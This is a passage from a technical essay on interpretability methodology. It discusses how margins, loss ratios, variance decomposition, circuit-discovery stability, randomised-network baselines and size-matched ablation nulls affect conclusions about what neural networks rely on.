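Dividing by the original loss might look like a way to put easy and hard inputs on the same scale. In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018), "model reliance" is a ratio of this kind. To compute it, a researcher replaces one input variable with its value from an unrelated observation, which makes the variable uninformative but keeps its overall distribution, and then calculates

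$$\mathrm{MR} = \frac{\text{average loss with the variable switched}}{\text{average loss without switching}}.$$

A value of 2 means that the loss doubles, and a value of 1 means that the model's accuracy doesn't depend on the variable.

The ratio suits the question Fisher and colleagues asked, how much a model's accuracy over a whole dataset depends on a variable, but it is misleading for comparing inputs. When a feature contributes one unit of margin, the ratio approaches 2.72 on inputs where the model is confidently right and 1 on inputs where it is confidently wrong. Averages have the same problem. For A and B together, the total loss rises from 0.49 to 1.02, a ratio of 2.08, which is nearly the ratio for B alone because A contributes so little to either total. Adding C, a single confident mistake, lowers the ratio to 1.34 and hides most of the apparent reliance. For the same reason, a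 model that becomes more accurate can seem to rely more on a feature whose contribution to the margin hasn't changed.

*Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* (2026) avoids ratios for a related reason. It tests models of people's choices against the policy that generated those choices, so the true effect of an ablation is known. That effect can be small, and dividing by it would make minor errors look large. The paper instead reports the original loss, the loss after ablation, the difference between them, and the gap on each trial between the model's change in choice probabilities and the true change. This last measure keeps errors in opposite directions from cancelling out.

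### Instability inside the network

In the examples so far, an intervention always moves the margin by the same amount. This corresponds to holding $J$ fixed in the gradient $J^\top(p - e_y)$ while the output-layer factor, $p - e_y$, varies. But $J$ can also vary between inputs, so an activation change of a given size may move the logits much further on some inputs than on others.

Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, found signs of both effects in image classifiers. They measured how steeply the class probabilities respond to small changes in the pixels, using the norm of the Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives. Across thousands of networks, those with a lower average norm tended to perform better on new images. Among individual test images, those with the highest norms were mostly misclassified, but some other misclassified images had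 norms many orders of magnitude smaller than those of correctly classified ones.

The output layer can explain this pattern. Novak and colleagues assumed that the logits respond to the pixels about equally strongly for every class and every image. The norm for the correct class's probability is then roughly proportional to

$$e^{-L}(1 - e^{-L}),$$

which is $p(1-p)$ written in terms of the loss. It peaks at a loss of 0.69 and is tiny for confident errors. Measurements on 1,000 test images in a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, followed this curve closely. The assumption leaves no room for internal differences between images, so the close fit suggests that the output layer produced much of the variation. Consistent with this, the sensitivity of the logits predicted test performance less well than the sensitivity of the probabilities did.

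Novak and colleagues also used a measure that does not involve the output layer. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative, and the measure counts how often these units switch on or off as the network's input moves along a path. On a path through three training images of handwritten digits, the count fell near each image and rose in between. Networks trained on random labels also had more switches than networks trained on correct ones. This suggests the function a network computes really is more irregular away from familiar inputs.

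Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, compared networks trained on image datasets with true labels to networks trained on the same kind of data with some or all of the labels shuffled. A network could fit the shuffled labels only by memorising them. All the trained networks got nearly every training image right. The researchers then ablated units in random order, setting each to zero, and measured accuracy on the training images. Networks trained on shuffled labels generally lost accuracy after fewer ablations. They also tolerated less noise added to their units, even though the researchers scaled the noise to each unit's normal variation. Among 200 networks with the same architecture, trained on unaltered CIFAR-10, the five that generalised best withstood more ablation than the five that generalised worst.

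Morcos and colleagues describe this as greater "reliance" on single directions, but the results fit fragility at least as well. Zeroing units in random order can't show that a network uses any particular content. Networks that start with equal accuracy can also have different margins. A network that has memorised its training images may get every one right by a thinner margin, in which case the same internal damage would change more of its answers.

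In their reply, *Detecting Memorization in ReLU Networks*, Collins, Bigdeli and Süsstrunk (2018) also found that memorising networks were more vulnerable to random ablation. But when they removed the directions that best summarised a layer's activity on a batch of images, the networks trained without shuffled labels were harmed most, even though they had withstood random ablation best. We would expect this if those networks relied on the removed directions. However, the ablations weren't matched for size. Collins and colleagues also found that a few directions capture more of the activity in networks that generalise well, so the ablation probably removed more of the activity in these networks.

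Ren, Luo and Li (2026), in *APEX*, measured how stable an image classifier's answer was for each image. They added Gaussian noise after every activation layer, ran each image up to 1,000 times, and recorded its "escape noise", the lowest noise level at which the classifier kept its original answer in at most half the runs. In a CIFAR-10 network, average escape noise fell steadily as the share of random labels in the training data rose. Adding noise to the pixels or weights instead showed no consistent trend. Images with low escape noise also tended to have high memorisation scores, meaning that networks are much more likely to classify them correctly if those exact images were in the training data.

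As training went on, the network's confidence kept rising while average escape noise hardly changed. Ren and colleagues conclude that escape noise reflects the geometry of the activations, not the scale of the logits. Part of this result follows from their definition of escape noise, because doubling every logit makes a network more confident without changing which answer comes first. Escape noise avoids the distortion from the softmax, but it depends on the size of the margin relative to how strongly the noise moves it. A low value could therefore mean either a thin margin or strong amplification inside the network. Ren and colleagues also did not scale the noise to the size of the activations, which would make a network with smaller activations seem more fragile.

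### How much the margin explains

*Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well the original margin predicts failures in language models, and whether internal measurements improve the prediction. The study used 500 questions from MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, and six rewrites of each. Rewording a question changes the model's activations indirectly. Qwen3-32B answered 399 of the original questions correctly and failed on 193 of their 2,394 rewrites. Gemma 4 31B answered 428 correctly and failed on 185 of 2,568 rewrites.

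Hu and colleagues predicted these failures from three numbers:

- the margin on the original question, meaning the correct option's lead over its closest rival;
- the displacement, meaning how far the rewrite moved the activation at a chosen layer;
- the gain, meaning how much that displacement grew or shrank by a later layer.

They tested the predictions on questions and types of rewrite that they had held out. The table gives the AUROC.

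| Model | Margin alone | All three numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.869 | 0.953 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.787 | 0.910 |

The margin does so well because a shift that barely reduces a large lead can reverse a small one. The gap between the columns is probably slightly overstated because Hu and colleagues chose the layers using the same questions. An AI screen judged that three of the six types of rewrite failed to preserve the original task, though the score was about as accurate on the rewrites that passed.

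Comparing rewrites of the same question gives stronger evidence of an internal effect. For 92 questions, Qwen failed on some rewrites and succeeded on others. Hu and colleagues paired each failed rewrite with each successful rewrite of the same question. The failed rewrite had the larger displacement in 68% of pairs and the larger gain in 78%. The original margin cannot explain either difference, because it is the same for every rewrite of a question.

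On ReClor, a set of logical reasoning questions, the margin alone had an AUROC of 0.956, higher than the combined score's 0.926. Replacing the gain with the displacement at the later layer raised the combined score's AUROC to 0.978, but Hu and colleagues developed this version after seeing the first result. Only 15 of the 604 rewrites failed, so none of these figures is precise. Still, they show that other measures may add little to a model of failures that already includes the margin.

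Even when the model failed, its response depended strongly on the direction of an intervention. Hu and colleagues took 72 failed rewrites and moved Qwen's activation at layer 54 of 64 halfway back to its value on the original question. This restored the correct answer in 51.4% of cases and raised the margin by 2.15 on average. Random vectors of the same length restored it in 2.8% of cases and raised the margin by 0.01. So a model close to an error is not equally sensitive to all changes of the same size. But this correction copies part of a late activation from a run that ended in the right answer, so it may carry that answer rather than any particular feature of the question.

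### Correcting for margin and loss

The easiest correction is to measure the effect on the margin itself, which can change an experiment's conclusions. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) patched MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL while the model recalled facts, and computed a ratio measuring how strongly the effect was concentrated on the last token of the subject's name. The ratio was 4.33 with probability as the output measure but 1.22 with the logit difference. Corrupting the prompt with noise instead of replacing tokens gave ratios of 1.74 and 0.77, respectively.

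*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends computing several measures and trusting the logit difference most where they disagree. One reason for this preference, given in *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), is that a component may push down an answer whose probability is already close to zero, which hardly changes the probability. The same paper also reports probabilities, partly because logit scales differ between models, so a difference of one unit may be large in one model and trivial in another.

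Measuring the margin removes the distortion from the output layer but leaves any internal instability in place. Researchers can address that instability by matching inputs or dividing them into groups. Suppose ablating a feature affects a model more on law questions than on medical questions. Before concluding that the model relies on the feature more in law, a researcher could compare only questions with similar original margins. With more than two answers, it helps to match on the loss as well, because the same lead over the closest rival can go with different probabilities for the remaining answers. The margin and loss should come from the run without the intervention, because the intervention changes both. Accuracy is a poor outcome for such comparisons because it can't fall further on questions the model already gets wrong.

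Another option is a partial correlation, which estimates how two quantities vary together once a third has been accounted for. If $s$ is the size of the effect, $e$ is error and $m$ is the original margin, then

$$r_{se\cdot m} = \frac{r_{se} - r_{sm}\,r_{em}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{sm}^2)(1-r_{em}^2)}}.$$

For example, suppose the effect correlates at 0.5 with error and −0.7 with the margin, and error correlates at −0.6 with the margin. The partial correlation between the effect and error, controlling for the margin, is then only 0.14, so the margin accounts for most of the apparent link between sensitivity and error.

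This formula removes only linear relationships. The sensitivity of a probability peaks at a margin of zero and falls equally on both sides, so in a balanced set of inputs its correlation with the margin can be zero even though the margin determines it completely. In that case, the correction does nothing. Comparing inputs within narrow bands of margin avoids this problem but needs more data.

### When the feature causes the error

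All these corrections assume that something other than the feature, such as the difficulty of the input, lowers the margin and raises the sensitivity. If the feature itself lowers the margin, controlling for the margin removes part of the effect the researcher wants to measure, a problem statisticians call over-adjustment.

Suppose a model chooses verbs partly by whether the nearest noun is singular or plural, which pushes it toward the wrong verb in sentences such as "The key to the cabinets is here". Suppose also that in two such sentences, the subject adds 1.5 units to the correct verb's margin over the wrong one, while the nearest noun subtracts 0.5 units in the first sentence and 2 in the second.

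| Sentence | Original margin | Margin without the nearest noun's influence | Effect of removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0 (right) | 1.5 | +0.5 |
| Second | −0.5 (wrong) | 1.5 | +2.0 |

The effect is larger on the error because the model relied more on the misleading noun there. Matching on the original margin would hide this. A sentence with a margin of −0.5 would be matched only with others at −0.5, and the model gets all of those wrong too, so the comparison would include no correct answers.

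The direction of the effect helps distinguish this case from fragility. Removing a misleading feature should raise the margin and repair the error, while unspecific damage rarely does so when there are many possible answers. In the second sentence, the loss falls from 0.97 to 0.20, a ratio of 0.21. Fisher and colleagues point out that model reliance can fall below 1, for instance when a model treats a variable as positively related to the outcome and the true relationship is negative. Researchers should therefore keep the sign of each effect and report separately on inputs where the feature helps and inputs where it misleads, because an average over both could be close to zero even for a feature the model uses constantly.

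A safer adjustment would use a measure of difficulty that the feature couldn't have influenced. In the example, the margin without the nearest noun's influence is 1.5 in both sentences, so they can still be compared after matching on that margin. In a real network, this margin depends on how the researcher removes the feature. Another model's margin on the same input might work instead, since inputs that are hard for one model are often hard for another. In the MMLU experiment, Qwen and Gemma tended to be fragile on the same questions, with a rank correlation of 0.44. But two models may share a misleading feature, in which case the adjustment would remove part of its effect. None of these choices is clearly right, so it makes sense to report the result with and without the adjustment.

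*Interpretability at Scale* (2023) provides direct evidence that a model can use its normal features when it makes mistakes. Wu, Geiger and colleagues tested Alpaca, an early open language model with 7 billion parameters, on judging whether a price lay between two bounds. It was right 85% of the time. Their causal model had two true-or-false variables: whether the price was above the lower bound and whether it was below the upper bound. They trained a search for the parts of the activation that carried these variables, and interchange intervention accuracy reached 86% at the best site.

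On 1,000 inputs that Alpaca got wrong, the figure was still 71%. The exchange also worked at similar layers and token positions, with a correlation of 0.84 with the original pattern. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model used the same mechanism and narrowly missed the right answer. The comparison with chance is less certain, because they give a baseline of about 50% for ordinary inputs but not for this subset. The fall from 86% to 71% could also mean that some errors arose in another way. Even so, discarding every wrong answer as unreliable would have removed many inputs on which the two variables still controlled the output.

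In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) used such variables to predict errors. They took the activation that carried a variable on a new input and inserted it into several inputs that Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered correctly. If the output changed as the causal model predicted, they took this as a sign that Llama's answer to the new input was right. They compared this method with Llama's own confidence on test sets in which half the answers were right. The table gives the AUROC for some of the tests.

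| Task | Model's confidence | Inserting the variable |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient's name, usual prompts | 0.935 | 0.999 |
| Recipient's name, names from another language | 0.767 | 0.997 |
| Price between two bounds, different currency | 0.631 | 0.856 |
| MMLU, usual prompts | 0.810 | 0.785 |

The method came first in eight of ten tests on unfamiliar kinds of prompts. It had no advantage on ordinary MMLU questions, which cover so many subjects that Huang and colleagues had only a very incomplete causal model. On the tasks they understood well, whether the model answered correctly depended largely on whether it had computed the variable properly. So controlling for correctness in an experiment on such a variable would also control for much of the variable's own variation.

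But a model can also rely heavily on a feature that has little association with its errors. Huang and colleagues found that some representations in early layers had strong causal effects but were poor predictors of correctness, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not its answer is correct.

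## Variation of a feature's effect across inputs

The same feature can have a large effect on one input and none on another, even when a researcher measures the effect on the margin and compares only inputs of similar difficulty. This variation may be a sign of fragility, or the model may use the feature only where it is relevant. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to find out what the effect varies with.

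### Two sources of variance

Let $S$ be a component's attribution score, for instance its natural indirect effect. The score depends on the input $x$ and on what the researcher puts in place of the component's own activation, which may come from a counterfactual input or from a random draw of noise. If the researcher samples both, $S$ is a random variable, and the law of total variance splits its variance into two parts:

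$$\mathrm{Var}(S) = \mathrm{Var}_x\big(\mathbb{E}[S \mid x]\big) + \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}(S \mid x)\big].$$

The between-input variance, on the left of the plus sign, measures how much the average effect differs from one input to another. The within-input variance, on the right, measures how much the effect varies for a fixed input as the counterfactual or the noise draw changes.

Suppose intervening on feature A changes the margin by 2 on half the inputs and by 0 on the rest, whichever counterfactual the researcher uses. Intervening on feature B changes the margin on every input by 1 plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

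| Feature | Mean effect | Between-input variance | Within-input variance | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The mean and the total variance are the same for both features. A researcher who tries only one counterfactual per input can't separate the between-input variance from the within-input variance. Averaging $k$ draws per input only partly solves this, because the variance of the averages is the between-input variance plus $1/k$ of the within-input variance. With four draws per input, feature B's average effect would seem to vary between inputs with a standard deviation of 0.5, although its true average is 1 everywhere. The researcher therefore has to estimate the within-input variance from the repeated draws and subtract $1/k$ of it from the variance of the averages.

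"Input-conditioned attribution variance" can serve as a name for the between-input variance, but it is not a settled term, and no published work appears to use the exact phrase. A statistician might even take it to mean $\mathrm{Var}(S \mid x)$, the variance at a fixed input. Related quantities in the literature measure other things:

- Jin, Zhu and Fletcher (2026), in *Feature Attribution for Deep Learning Models through Total Variance Decomposition*, split the variance of a model's decisions, and define a feature's attribution score as the share that the feature explains. The variance they split belongs to the output, whereas here it belongs to the score.
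- *Training independent subnetworks for robust prediction* (2020) uses the conditional variance of activations in a network that processes several inputs at once, to find out which activations serve which input.
- Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RoSHAP*, study how attribution scores vary when they resample the training data and refit the model. In one cancer dataset, three refitted models all classified perfectly but had clearly different top-ranked genes.
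- *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) covers differences between repeated runs of SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the input variables, including runs with the same model and the same individual.

A reported "attribution variance" therefore means little until the researcher states what varied and what stayed fixed.

### Why neither part is a test for fragility

A large within-input variance can come from reliance as well as fragility, depending on what the counterfactuals contain. In the agreement example, copying in the activation from a singular sentence lowered the margin for "are" by 4. Copying in the activation from another plural sentence should hardly change the margin. If half the counterfactuals are singular and half are plural, the effect on this one input has a standard deviation of 2, all of it due to grammatical number, as expected if the model relies on the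 feature. A researcher can check by grouping the counterfactuals by content and measuring how much variation remains within each group. If the replacement activations are pure noise instead, content can't explain the differences in effect between draws.

A small within-input variance does not rule out fragility either. Zero ablation and steering with a fixed vector involve no random choice, so they give the same result every time on a given input, no matter how fragile the site is.

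Conditional use can make the between-input variance very large. Researchers often report variation as a coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the size of the mean. If a feature has the same effect on a fraction $p$ of inputs and no effect on the rest, its coefficient of variation is

$$\sqrt{(1-p)/p}.$$

Suppose a feature has the same effect on every input where it matters and no effect on the rest. The standard deviation of its effect divided by the mean is then 1 if it matters on half the inputs and 3 if it matters on a tenth of them, even though neither feature is unstable.

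Differences in margin between inputs can produce coefficients of variation just as large. In the earlier table, removing a feature always lowered the margin by one unit, yet the drops in probability on inputs A, B and C have a coefficient of variation of about 1.1. Instability inside the network can also increase the variance between inputs, even when effects are measured on the margin.

### Predicting the effect from context

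A better test is whether the effect varies with the context that ought to matter. The researcher first writes down when the model should use the feature, then measures the feature's effect on the margin for many inputs, with several counterfactuals for each. Next, the researcher fits a rule that predicts the average effect from the context on part of the data, and checks how much of the variation it explains in the rest. Holding inputs out is essential because a researcher who tries enough descriptions of the context will find one that fits by chance. Holding out whole sentence templates is safer, since prompts that differ only in a noun may be near-duplicates.

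Even a perfect rule can't explain the noise left in the averages. The highest share it can be expected to explain is

$$\frac{\sigma_B^2}{\sigma_B^2 + \sigma_W^2/k},$$

where $\sigma_B^2$ and $\sigma_W^2$ are the between-input and within-input variances. If the two are equal and there are four draws per input, the ceiling is 0.8.

The researcher should compare the original margin with the context as predictors of the effect. If the margin predicts the effect equally well, and the context adds nothing after controlling for the margin, the researcher has no evidence that relevance explains the variation. If the context predicts the effect among inputs with similar margins, differences in difficulty are a much less likely explanation.

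An experiment in *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) comes close to this test. GPT-2 had to supply a recipient's name, and the experiment examined ten sparse-autoencoder features at layer 9, each most active when one particular name is the answer. On held-out prompts, ablating a feature lowered the logit difference by 0.67 on average when its name was the answer, and had essentially no effect otherwise. Averaging over all prompts would hide most of this effect, giving only 0.067 for a name that is the answer in one prompt out of ten. Ablating 15 such features together lowered the mean logit difference only from 3.71 to 3.33, and accuracy from 100% to 98.4%.

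The result supports conditional use, but part of it follows from the method. The ablation subtracts the feature's contribution to the activation, so it removes almost nothing where the feature is inactive. Subtracting an unrelated direction, by the same amount as the ablation removes on each prompt, might also have an effect only on prompts where the name is the answer. A stricter test would compare prompts on which the feature is equally active but only some of which have the name as the answer.

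### How much attribution scores vary in practice

Méloux and colleagues made the most detailed measurements of this variation. They treat finding a circuit as a statistical estimation problem, in which a component's true importance is its average indirect effect over all relevant inputs and counterfactuals, and any experiment estimates that average from a sample. In GPT-2 small, they scored edges, the connections through which one component's output reaches another. They computed exact scores on two tasks: supplying a recipient's name, and completing a year so that it is later than one in the prompt.

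Méloux and colleagues found that the standard deviation of an edge's exact score was often close to half its mean, a coefficient of variation of about 0.5. These scores involve no approximation, so the variation isn't approximation error. But they calculated it over pairs of an input and a counterfactual, which mixes the between-input and within-input variances. A coefficient of 0.5 is also compatible with a consistent effect on most inputs. An edge with the same effect on 80% of inputs and none on the other 20% would have a coefficient of exactly 0.5. On the year task, they measured a difference in probabilities, so differing margins probably contributed to the variation. That can't be the whole explanation, because they also found high variation on the recipient's-name task, where they measured logits.

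Exact scores take too long to compute in most studies. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates them from the gradient by multiplying the change in an activation by the slope of the output measure at the original activation. With EAP, the coefficient of variation was often above 1. Méloux and colleagues attribute the increase to approximation noise, but they also report that EAP scores generally had a lower standard deviation than the exact scores. The coefficient rose because EAP lowered the mean proportionally more than the standard deviation.

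Méloux and colleagues then tested whether resampling the data changes the circuit. They drew 100 bootstrap datasets by sampling the original inputs with replacement, and ran the whole discovery procedure on each using EAP-IG, a version of EAP that averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs. They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The index averaged 0.561 across three models and three tasks, with one combination missing. Two circuits of equal size with this index share about 72% of their edges.

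The average ranges from 0.33 for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the year task to 1.00 for GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement. The perfect score means little because the circuit for that task had only one edge under nearly every setting. Without it, the average over the other seven combinations falls to 0.50. A stable circuit can also be wrong. For the two Llama models on agreement, the index was 0.66 and 0.69, but the circuits' answers differed from the full model's on 80% and 75% of inputs.

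Circuits were more stable across newly generated datasets (average Jaccard index 0.790) and paraphrased prompts (0.799) than across bootstrap samples. The paraphrasing experiment left out the agreement task. On the other two tasks, the bootstrap average was 0.43, so the gap between paraphrasing and bootstrapping is larger than the difference between their overall averages. Circuits may vary more across bootstrap samples because each sample repeats some inputs and omits others, and so contains only about 63% of the distinct inputs in the original data.

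The variation in exact scores seems too small to explain this instability by itself. If an edge's score has a coefficient of variation of 0.5, its average over 100 inputs has a standard error of only 5% of the mean. Much of the instability probably comes from the last step, which keeps some edges and discards the rest. When many edges have similar scores, a small error can change which of them are kept.

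The choice of method also mattered. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the year task, changing how the procedure averaged scores and what it patched in produced circuits of 28 and 10 edges that shared only three edges (a Jaccard index of 0.086), yet had error rates of 19% and 20%. In GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues varied many choices at once and collected 330 circuits for this task. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 possible edges appeared in any circuit, and just seven appeared in more than 80% of them. The procedure narrowed the search a great deal, but it did not select most of those edges consistently.

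In another experiment, they created counterfactuals by adding Gaussian noise, at amplitudes from 0.01 to 5, to the token embeddings, the vectors that first represent a model's input. The components that appeared important changed with the amplitude, and the overlap between circuits varied most near 0.2. A circuit found at one amplitude is therefore evidence about the model's response to disturbances of that size.

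Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. In their bootstrap results, only the one-edge agreement circuit passes. They note that they have exact scores for just one small model, that they tested only the EAP family of methods, and that all three tasks follow simple linguistic rules. The Jaccard index counts every edge equally, so it could be low for a circuit whose core is stable but whose minor edges vary.

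### Instability of the estimator and of the model

Exact scores vary across inputs because of the model and the chosen counterfactuals. Gradient estimates of those scores also contain error from the estimation method, which can look like variation across inputs. Gradient methods are deterministic, so rerunning one reproduces the same error, and the law of total variance can't separate that error from a real difference between inputs. Researchers can check for it by computing exact scores on a subset of inputs and comparing them with the estimates.

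Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, made this comparison and found a weak relationship, with $R^2 = 0.27$. The line of best fit had a slope of 0.531, which they took as a sign that the gradient method overestimates effects by a factor of about two. However, an $R^2$ of 0.27 implies a correlation of 0.52, so we would expect about the same slope if the two sets of scores had the same spread but agreed poorly. For one edge they examined closely, the gradient method did overestimate the effect, because the effect levelled off as the activation moved towards its new value.

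The reason for such errors is visible in the Taylor expansion. If patching changes an activation by $\delta$, the true effect on the output measure $Y$ is

$$S = \nabla Y^\top \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta + \text{higher-order terms},$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. EAP keeps only the gradient term. According to *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026), the quadratic term usually makes up most of the error, and one further calculation, a Hessian-vector product, is enough to correct for it. The error can also be an underestimate. As *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* notes, the estimate is small wherever the gradient is close to zero at the original activation, even if the activation matters a great deal.

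EAP-IG reduces these problems but introduces another. It gives every point on the path between the inputs the same weight, even where the activation barely changes. Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 1 in the first half of the path, where the gradient is 2, and stays at 1 in the second half, where the gradient is 0. EAP-IG multiplies the total change by the average gradient and gets 1. Multiplying the gradient in each half by the change in that half and adding the results gives 2, which is the activation's actual contribution. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) presents a method based on this second calculation. The circuits it found from separate samples of 1,000 prompts overlapped with each other at least as much as those from EAP-IG, and often more, so a better estimator removed some of the instability.

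The differences between sentence templates remained. In GPT-2 small, the agreement templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Tassis and colleagues, 2026) traces a circuit for each prompt and reports a similar division in the recipient's-name task, where GPT-2 small's circuits split cleanly by the order in which the two names first appear. In both cases, a known property of the prompt predicts much of the variation, which would be surprising if the variation were only noise.

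Wu, Tonin and Cevher conclude that a model may have no single circuit for a task, but circuits with different edges may still perform the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a task that requires copying a token from earlier in the prompt, varying only how common the tokens were in the training data. The circuits for rare and common tokens had different edges, but edges found only with one kind of token also helped with the others. In every model except the smallest, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance.

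To check that their method could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the prompt when given one cue and answer from memory when given another. Direct ablations confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and the method found differences in both edges and function. On the copying task, it could reliably detect accuracy advantages as small as about 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model, so it would probably have detected a difference large enough to matter.

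A comparable transfer test would show how much the template groups matter. Wu, Tonin and Cevher describe a case in which patching a circuit from another prompt to encourage plural verbs encouraged singular ones instead. We would expect this if the computations differed, but it is only one case.

The way researchers score a circuit can create further variation. A common measure of a circuit's unfaithfulness is

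$$U = \left|1 - \frac{Q_{\text{circuit}}}{Q_{\text{model}}}\right|,$$

where each $Q$ is the change in output when the input changes from its altered version to the original. If the circuit's $Q$ differs from the model's by 0.1, then $U$ is 0.2 when the model's $Q$ is 0.5, but 20 when it is 0.005. Wu, Tonin and Cevher found that prompts with extreme values of $U$ usually had a $Q_{\text{model}}$ close to zero and tended to have smaller absolute errors than other prompts. The coefficient of variation has the same weakness for edges whose average effect is close to zero.

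Because an explanation's stability depends so much on the attribution method, Elangovan and Ting (2026) argue in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* that claims about it should either cover several methods or apply explicitly to one. But agreement between methods is weaker evidence than agreement with exact patching, because two gradient methods can share an error.

### Testing against randomised networks

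A stable result can still be an artefact if the method would have found something similar in an untrained network. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found apparent responses because they had not corrected for the number of comparisons. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) that interpretability has the same problem, since several of its methods give plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

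Their remedy is to repeat the entire analysis on $B$ randomised copies of the network, including any search for the best layer or component. If $T$ measures how well the explanation fits, the p-value is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{T_{\text{random}} \ge T_{\text{trained}}\}}{B+1}.$$

Twenty copies are enough for a p-value of 0.048, as long as the trained network beats all of them.

Comparing probes on a trained model with probes on randomised copies changed the results of standard probing experiments. At every layer of BERT, probes for whether a film review is positive did much better than guessing, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on 100 randomised copies at any layer. For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the randomised copies. The other layers may still contain the information, because the words themselves carry much of it and it survives a pass through random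 layers. The comparison isolates the part that training added.

The right kind of randomisation depends on the question. In a third experiment, the researchers probed Pythia-160m for the locations of named places and randomised only the layers above the token embeddings. Probing the embeddings alone gave an $R^2$ of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 after the randomised layers. The trained model's final layers did clearly better, so they had added to the spatial information already in the embeddings. Other options include randomising a single block, rotating the activations at one layer, or using a checkpoint from early in training.

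All three experiments measure what a probe can decode, but the same test works for interventions. Finlayson and colleagues ran a simple version on their randomly weighted copy of GPT-2. In a study of variation, $T$ could be the share of between-input variance that the context explains on held-out inputs. A higher $T$ in the trained network than in the randomised copies would show that the pattern depends on what the network learned. It would not rule out fragility, because training can also create sites that are easily disturbed.

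Randomised copies also can't help when several explanations fit the trained network equally well. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues give the example of a network in which two components, $A$ and $B$, both copy a true-or-false input $X$, and the output is true if either of them is. A circuit containing only $A$ reproduces every output, as does one containing only $B$. A discovery method that picked between them at random would often return circuits with no component in common, so its results would look completely unstable although the network never changed. Testing more inputs would not distinguish the two circuits, but setting $A$ to true when $X$ is false would, because the network then outputs "true" while the circuit containing only $B$ still predicts "false".

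## Comparison with perturbations of the same size

A size-matched null is applied to the trained network itself, so it can show that training has made a site easily disturbed, which a comparison with randomised copies of the network can't.

### Building the control

Suppose a researcher ablates one block of a network by replacing the block's output $o$ with its average over a reference set, $\bar{o}$. The control then has four steps.

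1. Record the perturbation that the ablation adds to the residual stream at each token, $\delta = \bar{o} - o$.
2. Scramble it. A shuffled null moves the numbers in $\delta$ to different channels (the coordinates of the vector), with one random permutation for all inputs and tokens. A sign-flip null leaves each number in its channel but reverses the sign of about half of them.
3. Run the network with the block's own output in place, and add the scrambled vector at the point where the ablation acted.
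4. On the same inputs, subtract the damage the null does from the damage the ablation does.

If $\delta$ is (3, −1, 0, 2), a shuffled null might be (0, 2, 3, −1) and a sign-flip null (−3, −1, 0, −2). All three vectors have norm $\sqrt{14}$. In channels whose sign is not flipped, the sign-flip null makes the same change as the ablation. In the flipped channels, it changes $o$ to $2o - \bar{o}$, which is twice as far from the average as $o$ is.

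*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* calls the result of the subtraction the content effect. For block $b$ of an image classifier it is

$$C_b = 100 \times \mathbb{E}_i\big[\mathbf{1}_{\text{null}}(i) - \mathbf{1}_{\text{real}}(i)\big],$$

where each indicator is 1 if the network classifies image $i$ correctly under that intervention. A positive value means that the real ablation costs more accuracy than the null, in percentage points.

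A block whose removal costs 0.1 points can hardly have a content effect of 1 point, so comparing models also requires a measure relative to damage. The study's content share, $R$, is the square root of a ratio:

$$R^2 = \frac{e_1 + e_2 + \dots}{d_1^2 + d_2^2 + \dots}, \qquad e_b = \max(0,\ C_b^2 - v_b),$$

where $d_b$ is the accuracy lost when the researcher ablates block $b$, and $v_b$ is the sampling variance of $C_b$. Random error increases $C_b^2$ by $v_b$ on average, so the formula subtracts it. Take two blocks with damage of 1.0 and 0.2, content effects of 0.3 and 0.1, and a sampling variance of 0.01 each. The share is $\sqrt{0.08/1.04}$, or 0.28, compared with 0.31 without the correction. Because negative terms count as zero, some upward bias remains. Squaring also discards the sign of each content effect, so a null that does more damage than the ablation raises $R$ too.

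A content effect near zero leaves open whether the network relies on the block's content. The ablation removes that content, while the null leaves it in place and adds noise. If both do the same damage, the damage from the ablation is no evidence that the network relies on the content. But the network may still rely on it, because losing useful information could happen to do as much damage as adding noise.

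### Single blocks in MambaVision

MambaVision is a family of image classifiers that combine attention blocks, which let image patches use information from one another directly, with Mamba blocks, which go through the patches in order and update a running state. The MambaVision study ablated every such block in three model sizes (T, S and B), using all 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

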